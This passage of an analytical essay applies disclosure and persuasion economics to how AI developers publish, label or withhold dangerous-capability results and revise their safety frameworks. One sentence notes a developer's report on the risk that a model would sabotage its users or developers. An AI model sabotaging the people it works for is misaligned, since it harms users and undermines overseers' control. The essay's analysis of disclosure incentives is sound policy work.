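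Bertomeu and colleagues treat cases like this as uncertainty about the cost of disclosure, which the sender knows and the receiver has to guess. Here the cost is prohibitive for a tenth of developers and zero for the rest. A developer's judgement of danger can affect this cost. A more worried developer may sincerely believe that publishing would help attackers, and so withhold more than a less worried one with the same result. The public sees its caution as an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

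Security usually requires a developer to hide how an attack works, as OpenAI did with Astra's browser attack, but the developer can usually still report that the model succeeded. If only one score in a hundred had to stay secret, developers would withhold 9% of the other scores instead of 24%.

A trusted person who has seen the full result could reduce the doubt further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes letting developers request redactions of sensitive information from an outside assessor's report, and letting the assessor say whether the redactions are material to its conclusions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call for tiered disclosure, in which some readers would see more than others. In the model, showing the result to a few trusted readers reduces strategic silence towards the public only if those readers can tell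 the public something about it.

### When the most dangerous results need secrecy most

In reality, the need for secrecy probably rises with the danger. A developer whose model finds hundreds of serious security flaws has much more to hide from attackers than one whose model finds none. Suppose the chance that a result needs secrecy is a fifth of its danger score, rising from zero for a harmless model to 20% for the most dangerous. A tenth of all results still need secrecy, but silence now suggests a more dangerous result, so developers without a good reason for silence gain less by being mistaken for those that have one. In a more extreme case, the results that need secrecy are exactly the most dangerous tenth.

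| Which tenth of results must stay secret | Score the public expects after silence | Share of all results withheld by choice |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.76 | 22% |
| A tenth weighted towards dangerous results | 0.81 | 15% |
| The worst tenth | 0.95 | none |

In the last row, a developer with a score of 0.85 publishes because silence would make people expect a 0.95. Strategic withholding has disappeared, but the public still doesn't see the results that would worry it most. It learns that each silent developer has a very dangerous model, so the phrase "withheld for security reasons" is itself alarming. A developer with a score from 0.90 to just below 0.95 would face more pressure than its score warrants and couldn't publish the score to correct this.

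These calculations assume that the public knows how secrecy and danger are related. If people wrongly believed that security reasons for withholding results were unrelated to danger, they would still expect a score of 0.76 when a developer stayed silent, and the developers with the most dangerous models would benefit from the mistake.

### The risk of getting caught

A developer that withholds a result may face a lawsuit or a fine if the result comes out. In the example with p = 0.9, suppose that a developer hiding a result expects to pay a penalty of 0.15 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, and that a developer without a result pays nothing. The threshold then rises from 0.76 to 0.88, and the share of results withheld falls from 24% to 12%.

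The penalty also improves the public's view of silent developers. The public now expects a silent developer to have a score of 0.73 instead of 0.76, because fewer of the silent developers are hiding a result. With an expected penalty of 0.5, every developer that has a result publishes it, so silence leaves the public's expectation at 0.5 and developers with no result no longer face a stigma.

Marinovic and Varas study this effect over time. In their model, a firm's value can be high or low, only the manager sees it change, and disclosing good news costs money, unlike disclosing bad news. If outside news reveals that the firm's value has fallen, a manager who concealed the fall risks a penalty. Their examples include GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion in a case over withheld information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia, and Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion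 over its handling of unintended acceleration.

Without the risk of litigation, a firm's share price falls gradually while it stays silent, because investors suspect an undisclosed setback. Eventually a healthy firm pays to disclose its good news, and investors conclude that any firm still silent is in trouble. If the risk of litigation is high enough, investors expect firms in trouble to start disclosing their bad news once the price has fallen far enough. Continued silence then becomes somewhat reassuring, so healthy firms can stay silent and save the cost of disclosure. For the same reason, a strict duty to report dangerous results could lead AI developers to publish fewer reassuring ones without making the public more suspicious.

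In this model, firms with bad news don't always disclose it. If investors were certain that every firm with bad news would disclose it immediately, silence would prove a firm healthy and its share price would jump, tempting firms with bad news to stay silent. Only a large enough expected penalty removes that temptation. Marinovic and Varas also add a whistle-blower who decides whether investigating is worth the expense. Some concealment must then remain however large the penalty, because nobody would pay to investigate firms that never hid anything.

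The effect of a penalty for nondisclosure depends on who receives the money. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers in proportion to what they overpaid. Suppose a buyer pays 60 for something worth 40 because the seller said nothing, and the seller has an even chance of having to refund the overpayment of 20. The seller keeps 50 on average, more than the 40 it would get by disclosing. Buyers who expect compensation will also pay more when the seller is silent, so larger damages can lead to less disclosure. This could apply to an AI developer's business customers if their contracts entitled them to damages. It applies less well to the general public, which would receive nothing from a fine paid to the state and so would have no reason to worry less about a silent developer.

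Lawsuits can also make publication riskier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) describes a study of US securities fraud cases that found firms were more likely to do badly in court if they had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls. It also cites earlier research that found firms can reduce their legal risk by revealing bad news early. The cases concern what companies told investors, not what they told the public about dangerous products, but an AI developer could face a similar choice. A detailed system card might protect the developer from accusations of hiding a danger, or give a plaintiff evidence that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

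## Publishing a risk label instead of the result

A developer that sees risks in both withholding a result and publishing it in full can instead publish a broad label, such as "High" or "below threshold". Developers usually define these labels in a policy document before they test the AI model. In the disclosure models described so far, by contrast, the developer sees its result before deciding whether to publish it. Choosing the labeling rule first can help the developer, because a well-chosen label can bring less pressure than either silence or full publication, even if the public knows exactly how and why the developer assigns its labels.

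### A rule chosen in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out when such a rule benefits the party that chooses it. In their model, a sender chooses a rule for turning the truth into public messages. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates her beliefs correctly and then acts. The sender can't change the rule or suppress the message afterwards.

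Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows 70% of defendants are innocent and the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

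The same arithmetic works for a developer. Suppose that the developer and the public both put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 0.7, and that the public puts pressure on the developer only if it thinks the chance is above 0.5. If the developer publishes nothing, it faces pressure for certain. If it publishes everything, it faces pressure with probability 0.7, whenever the model is dangerous. But suppose it gives a "pass" label to every safe model and to three in seven dangerous ones. Out of 100 such models:

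| Label | Safe models | Dangerous models | Chance of danger, given the label | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | No |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 1 | Yes |

The probability of pressure falls to 0.4. The public knows that half of the passing models are dangerous, but 0.5 is just low enough for it to tolerate them. It puts the probability of danger at 0.5 60% of the time and at 1 the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 0.7. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can choose a rule to produce any set of beliefs in a rational receiver, provided those beliefs average to the prior.

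If the developer passed any more of the dangerous models, the public's belief that a passed model is dangerous would rise above 0.5, and a pass would no longer prevent pressure. If it passed fewer, it would face pressure more often than necessary. Under this policy, a "fail" label is always correct, and a "pass" label reassures the public just enough to prevent pressure.

A weak test that catches only four in seven dangerous models would have the same effect as choosing at random which ones get the safer label. A high threshold would too. Suppose that danger scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a developer faces pressure when the public expects a score above 0.4. If the developer published every score, it would face pressure over 60% of models. The label "below 0.8" would cover 80% of models, whose average score is exactly 0.4, so the developer would face pressure over only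 the most dangerous 20%. A model with a score of 0.75 would get the same label as one with a score of 0.05.

The pass label doesn't help a public with a threshold of 0.5, because such a public considers pressuring a safe model and leaving a dangerous one alone equally bad. Without any information, it would pressure all 100 models, including 30 safe ones. With the label, it leaves 60 models alone, including 30 dangerous ones. Full publication would have prevented both kinds of mistake.

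A stricter public gets a more informative label. If pressure began above 0.1, the developer could pass only about 3 dangerous models along with the 30 safe ones, and it would face pressure 67% of the time, not much less than with full publication. If the public started out at 0.4, on the other hand, and kept its line at 0.5, the developer would publish nothing, because it would face no pressure to begin with. (A developer that privately thought danger less likely than the public did would expect to issue fewer "fail" labels, but each label would have the same effect on the public.)

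### When a label beats silence or full publication

The label works so well in this example because pressure is all or nothing. In the previous sections, pressure rose in proportion to the danger the public expected, so by Milgrom's averaging argument, average pressure was the same whatever developers published. Other relationships between expected danger and pressure favour other policies. The table uses the same prior of 0.7 and the same pass label. Pressure is 0 when the public is sure that a model is safe and 1 when the public is sure that it is dangerous.

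| How pressure depends on the public's probability of danger, *p* | Publish nothing | Pass label | Publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: *p* | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slowly at first, then faster: *p*² | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Quickly at first, then levelling off: √*p* | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| All at once, above 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If people react little to a moderate risk but turn hostile as they approach certainty, the developer does best to publish nothing. If even a modest suspicion makes them almost as hostile as proof would, it does best to publish everything, because this clears safe models of suspicion and adds little hostility toward dangerous ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow state this result in terms of the sender's payoff, so their curves are the pressure curves turned upside down. They also give a way to find the best policy for a curve of any shape. Here,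 it means graphing pressure against the probability people assign to the model being dangerous, then pulling a string tight underneath the curve. The height of the string at the prior is the lowest average pressure that any disclosure rule can achieve. In the all-or-nothing case, the string runs from no pressure at 0.5 to full pressure at 1, and its height at 0.7 is 0.4.

Pressure from a single decision-maker with a yes-or-no choice, such as a regulator that can block a release, is closest to the all-or-nothing case. Pressure from a large and varied public is more gradual. If a hundred customers would each abandon the developer at a different probability of danger, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number who leave is proportional to the probability, and the developer gains nothing by publishing a label instead of the result. So the theory predicts the vaguest labels where a developer worries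 mainly about one official's threshold, and it gives much less reason to expect them where the developer worries mainly about general unpopularity.

### What developers report alongside their tiers

Developers' risk labels are capability tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two tiers. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place when a model reaches a tier, so it would have a reason to care whether a model reaches one even if the public didn't react.

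On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cybersecurity. The post defined the tier and listed precautions but gave no scores. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, which shows an advantage of labels that the persuasion model leaves out. A developer can publish a label long before it has a full set of results ready to publish. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating after more testing, and the system card later gave the scores.

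OpenAI, then, mostly publishes the tier alongside the results rather than instead of them. The tiers alone would have hidden a lot. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity, so anyone who followed only the labels would have seen no movement within that tier and then a sudden jump. Irregular's hacking challenges at least show how big the jump was, since Sol solved 34 of them and Astra solved 86.

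Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to disclosing more. Under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must include capability and behaviour evaluations, with their results, for each model it covers, and discuss whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed the policy's thresholds. Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, for public safety, or for other reasons. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. The first Risk Report is about a hundred pages long and has one redacted appendix.

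Neither company therefore comes close to publishing a bare "pass" or "fail". Kamenica and Gentzkow's model applies better to readers who see only the headline, who are probably the majority. It also applies to how developers turn scores into a tier, except that the model assumes the receiver knows the rule, and readers don't fully know the developers' rules. This makes the labels harder to interpret. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether an AI model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. When a developer announces that an AI model is below such a threshold, the public can't work out how dangerous it might be and still get that label.

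### Whether a revisable framework counts as commitment

The pass label works only if the developer sticks to its rule. Once a developer knows that its model has failed, it would prefer to label the model a pass. If the public expected it to do so every time, a pass would carry no information, the public's belief would stay at 0.7, and the developer would always face pressure.

Kamenica and Gentzkow regard commitment as a strong assumption but a realistic one in some settings. American prosecutors must by law hand over evidence that favours the accused, schools publish their grading policies, and leading medical journals consider a trial only if it was registered before patients were enrolled. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a weaker assumption is enough. If the receiver knows which test the sender ran, and the sender can't fake the result, then letting the sender hide the result doesn't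 change the outcome. This follows from the unravelling argument, because people who know about the test will read silence as a fail. A developer could therefore commit itself just by announcing a test in advance, provided that it learned nothing beyond what the test showed.

An AI developer's framework is weaker than any of these, because the developer wrote it and can change it. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also oversees the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice.

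Some of the changes affect what a label means. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. It now wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing overall, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2025, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from its framework, so a model no longer gets a tier for it. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. A developer would be most tempted to change a threshold when a model is close to it, but OpenAI still rated Astra Critical two weeks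 later.

A rule that the developer might break can still work if the suspected chance of cheating is low enough. Suppose the public suspects a 20% chance that the developer would secretly change any given fail to a pass. Under the original rule, the public would expect 8 of the 40 failing models to pass too. It would then put the chance of danger after a pass at 0.56, and the developer would face pressure every time. The developer can compensate with a stricter rule that passes only two in seven dangerous models, or 20 of them. The public would expect it to relabel 10 of the other 50, which brings the number of dangerous models that pass back to 30. The public's belief after a pass returns to 0.5 and the probability of pressure to 0.4. Moderate distrust therefore requires a stricter official standard but doesn't make pressure more likely. Once the suspected chance of cheating exceeds three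 in seven, no standard is strict enough to prevent pressure after a pass, and the label becomes useless.

Open revisions do less damage than quiet ones because people can see them and adjust. A developer that loosened a threshold just after a bad result would practically reveal the result. Frequent revisions for other reasons make the result harder to infer, much as in Dye's model developers with no result make it harder to identify those hiding one. With five versions in about five months, a developer could more easily pass off a convenient change as routine.

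The bigger gap in commitment is that the developer is free to decide what the results add up to, and outsiders can't observe how it decides. Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often and that fixed ones might miss new risks. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers. One would hope for such a report when a label becomes hard to trust, but publishing it was Anthropic's own choice.

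Observers disagree about how much people should have relied on these frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argued that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. Both can be right in the persuasion model, because breaking a promise makes the next one less valuable, but a promise that everyone expects the company to break has no value in the first place.

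Legal duties could bind a developer more firmly. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* to deal with laws such as the EU's AI Act, but the tiers are in the older Preparedness Framework, which the company can change and says it will continue to "use and evolve."

### Extra tests that nobody sees

Even a developer that keeps to its announced rule may run further tests in private and publish only the results it likes. Two recent papers examine whether a sender can still do as well as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model when the audience doesn't know how many tests the sender can run.

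*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026; first released in 2025) finds that a sender can often do as well without commitment as with it. The sender makes no promises, tests in secret and chooses which results to show, but it can't fake them. If it always wants the same reaction from its audience and can always run at least one test, there is an equilibrium in which it does exactly as well as with full commitment. In that equilibrium, it repeats one test as many times as it can and shows only the best outcome. The audience knows this and discounts the outcome, so each individual test has to be stricter.

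In the 0.7 example, suppose that half of developers can run the test once and half can run it twice, and that the public can't tell which is which. The test always passes safe models. A single run must now pass only about 32% of dangerous models, instead of 43%, to keep the overall share of them that end up with a pass at three in seven. Someone who took one pass at face value would then put the probability of danger at 0.43, but the public allows for a possible hidden fail and puts it at 0.5, the same as before. Hidden testing changes the test but not the amount of pressure or what the public learns.

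The conclusion is less favorable to the sender in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), where the sender commits publicly to a first test and can then run an unknown number of others in private. Whether it can still get its full-commitment payoff depends on whether a sender who learned the truth would ever want to reveal more than the first test did. If the first test gives only a pass or fail, the sender wouldn't want to reveal more. When a developer's safe model has a "pass", the developer already faces no pressure, so it gains nothing by proving that the model is safe.

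That changes when the public has more than two levels of reaction. Suppose that pressure on the developer is 0 when the public's probability of danger is at most a third, 1 when it is above a third but no more than two-thirds, and 3 when it is higher. If that probability starts at 0.7, the developer's best rule is to call 90 of every 100 models "moderate" (the 30 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones) and the other 10 "severe". The public then puts the danger of a "moderate" model at exactly two-thirds, which keeps the pressure at 1. Average pressure across all the models is 1.2, compared with 2.1 if the developer published every result.

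Now suppose that half of developers can run a further test that shows for certain whether their model is dangerous. Those with safe models will run it and publish the result, since this cuts the pressure on them from 1 to 0. Fifteen safe models leave the "moderate" group, the share of dangerous models among the remaining 75 rises to 80%, and the public reacts to all of them as severe. The developer therefore has to change its rule. Under Dai and colleagues' formula for this kind of case, it can then reduce average pressure to about 1.43 at best, which preserves three-quarters of its gain from vagueness. In extreme cases, with different thresholds and levels of pressure, it can lose nearly all of the gain, even if the public is almost certain that it can run the extra test.

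The papers differ partly because they make different assumptions about what audiences can believe after a surprise. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, an audience can remain suspicious of a developer that unexpectedly produces proof of safety, which discourages developers from producing it. Dai and colleagues require the audience to stop believing whatever the proof rules out. That requirement is more sensible where proof exists. But no capability test proves that a model is safe, since better prompting might always reveal more, and Arieli and Stewart note that a restriction of this kind has no effect if tests can never rule anything out completely. For AI, the theory therefore doesn't settle how much hidden testing would erode a developer's labels. It does suggest that the erosion would start with developers whose models sit low in a tier that worries people, because they have the most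 to gain by publishing the score behind the label.

Dai and colleagues also show that hidden tests don't harm the sender if the audience knows exactly how many it could have run. The sender can run that many, including uninformative ones if necessary, and show every result to prove that it has hidden nothing. Nobody outside an AI developer knows that number, and a developer can rerun an evaluation far more cheaply than a drug company can rerun a trial. Drug trials aren't a reassuring precedent anyway. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results to the US authorities within a year. Only 41% of the trials met that deadline.

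### The argument from bank stress tests

So far the vague label has benefited only the developer, but vagueness can arguably benefit everyone. The best-known application of this argument is to bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether banks could survive a crisis. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, says a planner might make everyone better off by publishing only partial information about banks' solvency, and lists a 2018 stress-test paper by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner among the theory's applications.

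Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 banks are weak and that investors will lend to a bank only if the chance that it is weak is at most 20%. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors lend to no one and even strong banks may collapse. If it publishes every bank's condition, the 70 strong banks get funds and the 30 weak ones fail. If it labels the 70 strong banks and 17 of the weak ones "sound", investors face a risk of just under 20% and lend to all 87. If the loans are enough for those 17 weak banks to survive, the vague label has prevented failures that full disclosure would have caused.

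Goldstein and Sapra (2012), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, warn that disclosure can also lead investors to give a test result more weight than its accuracy deserves. An investor deciding whether to pull out of a bank has to consider what other investors will do, and the published result is the one thing they have all seen. If the test was imprecise, the market may react mainly to its errors. Goldstein and Sapra add that banks may make worse long-term decisions to look good on the next test, and that traders may stop gathering their own information.

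They still favour publishing stress test results, but want regulators to limit the harm this can do, for instance by publishing results for the whole banking system instead of for each bank. They also recall the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when accounting rules let lenders carry mortgages at their original values after interest rates had risen. The losses emerged only gradually, and market values would arguably have exposed the problem earlier, when it was cheaper to fix. A capability tier can similarly hide a gradual change until a model reaches the next tier.

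The argument applies to AI only if the reaction to a published result can cause harm beyond what the danger justifies. In banking it clearly can, because a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Fear of a model doesn't make the model more capable, but it could still do damage if, say, officials banned a system that defenders needed for finding security flaws, or if customers left a candid developer for a careless one that published less. People would also have to react more sensibly to the label than to the score, and they might not, since "Critical" sounds at least as alarming as 86 out of 226. Some reactions are also useful, such as the British cybersecurity agency's warning after AISI published its results on Astra.

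Whatever bank regulators publish, they know each bank's figures and can make a weak bank raise capital. An AI developer's vague label protects the public in a similar way only if a government or another body with the power to act on the full results also sees them.

The hardest condition to meet concerns who designs the label. Goldstein and Sapra's discloser is a regulator that wants a stable financial system and might be vague about a weak bank because a panic would hurt everyone. An AI developer that designs its own tiers is like a bank grading itself. It may sincerely believe that the public would overreact, but a developer that only wanted to avoid pressure would say the same and might choose the same label. Goldstein and Sapra's preferred remedy is to publish results for the whole industry, which a single developer could not do.

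## When developer and public want the same outcome but judge the danger differently

In the models so far, a developer's own view of the danger had little effect on what it published, because the developer cared mainly about pressure. Its view matters much more if it wants people to worry as much as the true danger warrants. Such a developer withholds a result only when it thinks publishing would make people worry too much or too little.

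### A shared aim and two opinions

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who looks for evidence and a decision maker who acts on what the adviser shows her. Both want the action to match an unknown fact, and both lose by the square of the mismatch, so overreacting is as bad as underreacting and large mistakes are much worse than small ones. They differ only in their prior beliefs about that fact, and each knows the other's. Che and Kartik say the decision maker could stand for the general public, and her "decision" could simply be the opinion the public forms. Their leading example of an adviser is Galileo, who had to persuade people that the earth moves.

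Disclosure is again verifiable, but the adviser's search for evidence may fail. As in Dye's model, when he stays silent his audience can't tell whether he found nothing or is withholding evidence, and this stops the unravelling.

Suppose the public expects a new AI model to have a danger of 10, on a scale with no fixed ends, and a less worried developer expects 8. The difference of opinion, μ, is then −2. Each side's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so neither would be surprised to be off by 2. A test gives a score equal to the true danger plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 2. Anyone who sees the score should combine it with what they expected before:

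new estimate = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × earlier expectation

The weight on the evidence, ρ, is the variance of people's prior belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. Here it is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the test's typical error were 1 instead of 2, ρ would be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

A published result brings the two sides closer but doesn't make them agree. After a score of 14, the public's estimate is 12 and the developer's is 11. Whatever the score, the difference shrinks from μ to B = (1 − ρ)μ, which is −1 here, so a less worried developer that publishes thinks the public is overreacting by 1.

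### Which results stay hidden

Disclosure would cause that overreaction of 1, so the developer withholds a result if silence would leave the public's estimate within 1 of its own. The developer's estimates for withheld results therefore span a range of 2|B|. Each extra point of score raises the developer's estimate by ρ, so the withheld scores cover an interval of length 2|B|/ρ. In the example, that is 2 × 1/0.5, or 4.

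The position of the interval depends on what the public concludes from silence. If there is a 90% chance that the developer has a result, the public's estimate after silence is 11.2, and the developer withholds scores from 12.3 to 16.3.

| Score | Public's estimate if published | Developer's own estimate | Public's estimate after silence | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 11.2 | Publish |
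| 11 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 11.2 | Publish |
| 14 | 12 | 11 | 11.2 | Withhold |
| 18 | 14 | 13 | 11.2 | Publish |

The developer withholds a score of 14 because publishing it would make the public more worried than the developer thinks it should be, while silence leaves public worry at almost exactly the level the developer thinks is right. It publishes an 18 because that score alarms the developer too, and it would rather see the public overreact by 1 than underreact by 1.8. It also publishes an 11, even though that is slightly worse than the public expected, because people would assume something worse if they heard nothing.

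A more worried developer, one that expects a danger of 12, instead publishes alarming results and withholds moderately reassuring ones, from 3.7 to 7.7, because it thinks they would make people complacent. It still publishes an extremely reassuring result, such as a 2, because a result that low changes its own mind enough. A developer that regards a low score as only a lower bound could publish it with a warning, as OpenAI did with Astra's scores, or leave it out if it expects readers to ignore the warning.

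Outsiders might struggle to distinguish a less worried developer that wants the right public reaction from one that only wants to reduce pressure. With the same test and the same 90% chance of a result, the first hides scores from 12.3 to 16.3, and the second hides every score above 12.5. Their policies differ almost entirely for scores above 16.3, which the public expects only about once in 80 tests. If the developer's and the public's opinions were 4 apart instead of 2, the first developer would hide scores from 12.5 to 20.5, which covers practically every alarming result it could get.

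Che and Kartik's model predicts that a less worried developer would publish an extreme result, as OpenAI did with Astra's Critical rating. The decision is weak evidence for the model, though, because pressure over secrecy or the prospect of outside tests could have led the company to publish anyway.

### Why better tests reduce withholding

A more accurate test makes the two sides' earlier opinions matter less once they have seen the score. In the table, the difference of opinion stays at 2 and the chance of a result stays at 90%.

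| Weight on the evidence, ρ | Disagreement left after a result | Length of the withheld interval | Scores a less worried developer withholds | Share of results the public expects it to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 12.3 to 16.3 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 10.7 to 11.7 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 to 10.2 | 4% |

When ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the interval shrinks by three-quarters, but the share of withheld results falls only from 19% to 15% because the interval also moves towards the middle of the scale, where scores are more common. The public still benefits, because the results it misses are closer to what it already expected. A developer that only wanted less pressure would withhold about 18% of results in all three cases.

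An AI evaluation may have a low ρ even when it measures something precisely, because ρ depends on how much people can learn about the danger from the score. Astra's virology score concerned only one of the obstacles facing a novice, so two people can accept it completely and still disagree about whether the model could help someone cause an epidemic. More questions of the same kind would make the score more exact, but tests of the other obstacles would do more to settle that disagreement.

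Che and Kartik expect similar behaviour if the adviser can slant a result, at some disadvantage to himself, as well as withhold it. He would slant it more when the test is imprecise and when his opinion is further from the decision maker's. On this view, a developer deciding whether to count refusals as failures or successes might choose the count that fits its own opinion and sincerely believe it is the less misleading one.

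### How the public responds to silence

When the public in the example hears nothing, its estimate rises from 10 to 11.2, further from the developer's 8. Che and Kartik call this the "prejudicial effect". The public knows which results a less worried developer would want to hide, so it treats silence as a sign that the developer may have one of them. If the developer is more worried than the public, silence lowers the public's estimate to 8.8, again away from the developer's known opinion.

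The effect is stronger when the developer and the public disagree more or when a result is more likely to exist. If the chance of a result were 50% instead of 90%, silence would raise the public's estimate only to 10.3. The developer would still hide results in an interval of length 4, but it would run from 10.6 to 14.6.

The developer will think this suspicion is excessive. The public expects it to withhold 19% of its results, but the developer expects lower scores and so expects to withhold only about 6%. Che and Kartik nonetheless regard the suspicion as rational. They say the public may even have been rational to be slow to accept Galileo's view, since scientists with unorthodox opinions may not reveal evidence that contradicts those opinions.

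The prejudicial effect is hardest on a developer that really has no result. It thinks the right estimate is 8, but the public's estimate is 11.2, and would have stayed at 10 if the public had inferred nothing from silence. Before it knows what result it will have, a sincere developer would therefore like to commit to publishing everything. In the example, it expects an average squared mismatch between the public's estimate and its own of 1.3 with a credible promise to publish and 1.9 without one. Almost all of the difference comes from the one case in ten in which it has no result. If it turns out to have a score of 14, however, it will wish it hadn't promised.

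If the amount of testing were fixed, the public would do best with a developer that shared its opinion, because that developer would publish every result. (Che and Kartik also find that advisers who disagree have more reason to look for evidence, which can make some disagreement worthwhile.)

### The same silence from a different motive

Che and Kartik then consider an adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion but not her aims. In AI, this would be a developer that agrees with the public that the danger is probably 10 but wants the public to react as if it were 1 point lower than it is, perhaps because a strong reaction would hurt its business. Whatever the result, this developer wants the public's estimate to be 1 point lower than the result would make it, just as the less worried developer did. It therefore withholds the same scores, from 12.3 to 16.3, and the public is just as suspicious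 when it is silent.

In general, a difference of opinion μ and a bias in aims of (1 − ρ)μ lead to identical disclosure if the chance of a result is the same. Even if a leak revealed every score that a developer had ever withheld, and all of them lay between 12.3 and 16.3, it wouldn't show whether the developer had sincerely disagreed with the public or had been protecting its business. Critics who treat withholding as proof of bad faith are claiming more than they can know, and so is a company that offers its sincere beliefs as the only explanation.

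Both motives lead to the same withholding when the test's accuracy is fixed, so a change in accuracy separates them. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the sincere developer's remaining disagreement falls to 0.4, but the self-interested developer still wants a reaction 1 point too mild. The sincere developer then withholds scores from 10.7 to 11.7, while the self-interested one withholds a wider and higher range, from 11.7 to 14.2. If a developer keeps hiding clearly alarming results as its tests improve, its behavior is hard to explain by opinion alone.

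Whether a developer withholds alarming or reassuring results can also indicate its motive. OpenAI may well be less worried than the public about human extinction and more worried about what its models can already do to computer networks. If it withheld results only to correct what it saw as mistaken reactions, it would hide some alarming results about extinction and some reassuring ones about network attacks. A company protecting its business would have no reason to hide the reassuring results. Journalists and leakers have little interest in withheld good news, so this evidence may exist without anyone finding it.

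Forecasts would be more practical. A developer that sincerely expects a danger of 8 also expects its test scores to average 8, while one that privately agrees with the public expects them to average 10. If staff recorded their predictions before each evaluation, purely for internal use, an investigator could later compare those predictions with the company's public statements. The amount of testing a developer chose to do might also be a clue, because only a sincerely less worried developer expects the results to persuade the public.

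### When the developer knows something the public doesn't

Che and Kartik assume that the developer's initial opinion isn't based on private information. Real developers often do have such information, because they have used an AI model for months before anyone else sees it. When they do, their opinion is itself evidence about the danger.

Aumann (1976) proved the basic result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen entirely different evidence and never show it to each other. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

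Suppose the public and the developer both start with a 40% probability that a model is dangerous. The developer then runs a private test that clears 90% of safe models and 15% of dangerous ones. Of 100 such models, the test would clear 54 safe ones and 6 dangerous ones, so a clear result lowers the developer's probability to 10%. The developer announces only this figure. If the public believes the announcement and knows what kind of test the developer ran, it can work out that the result was clear, because a result flagging the model as dangerous would have raised the developer's probability to 85%. The public should then move to 10% too, without seeing the result.

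If the developer has run no test and has always thought the probability was 10%, the same announcement gives the public no reason to change its estimate of 40%. If the public can't tell which kind of developer it faces and thinks both are equally likely, it should lower its estimate to about 29%.

So the public should give a developer's opinion more weight when the developer has probably seen relevant evidence. The economists Cowen and Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But a stated opinion is useful only if the person really holds it. Opinions are much easier to fake than test scores, and a developer that wants less pressure might announce 10% whatever its test showed.

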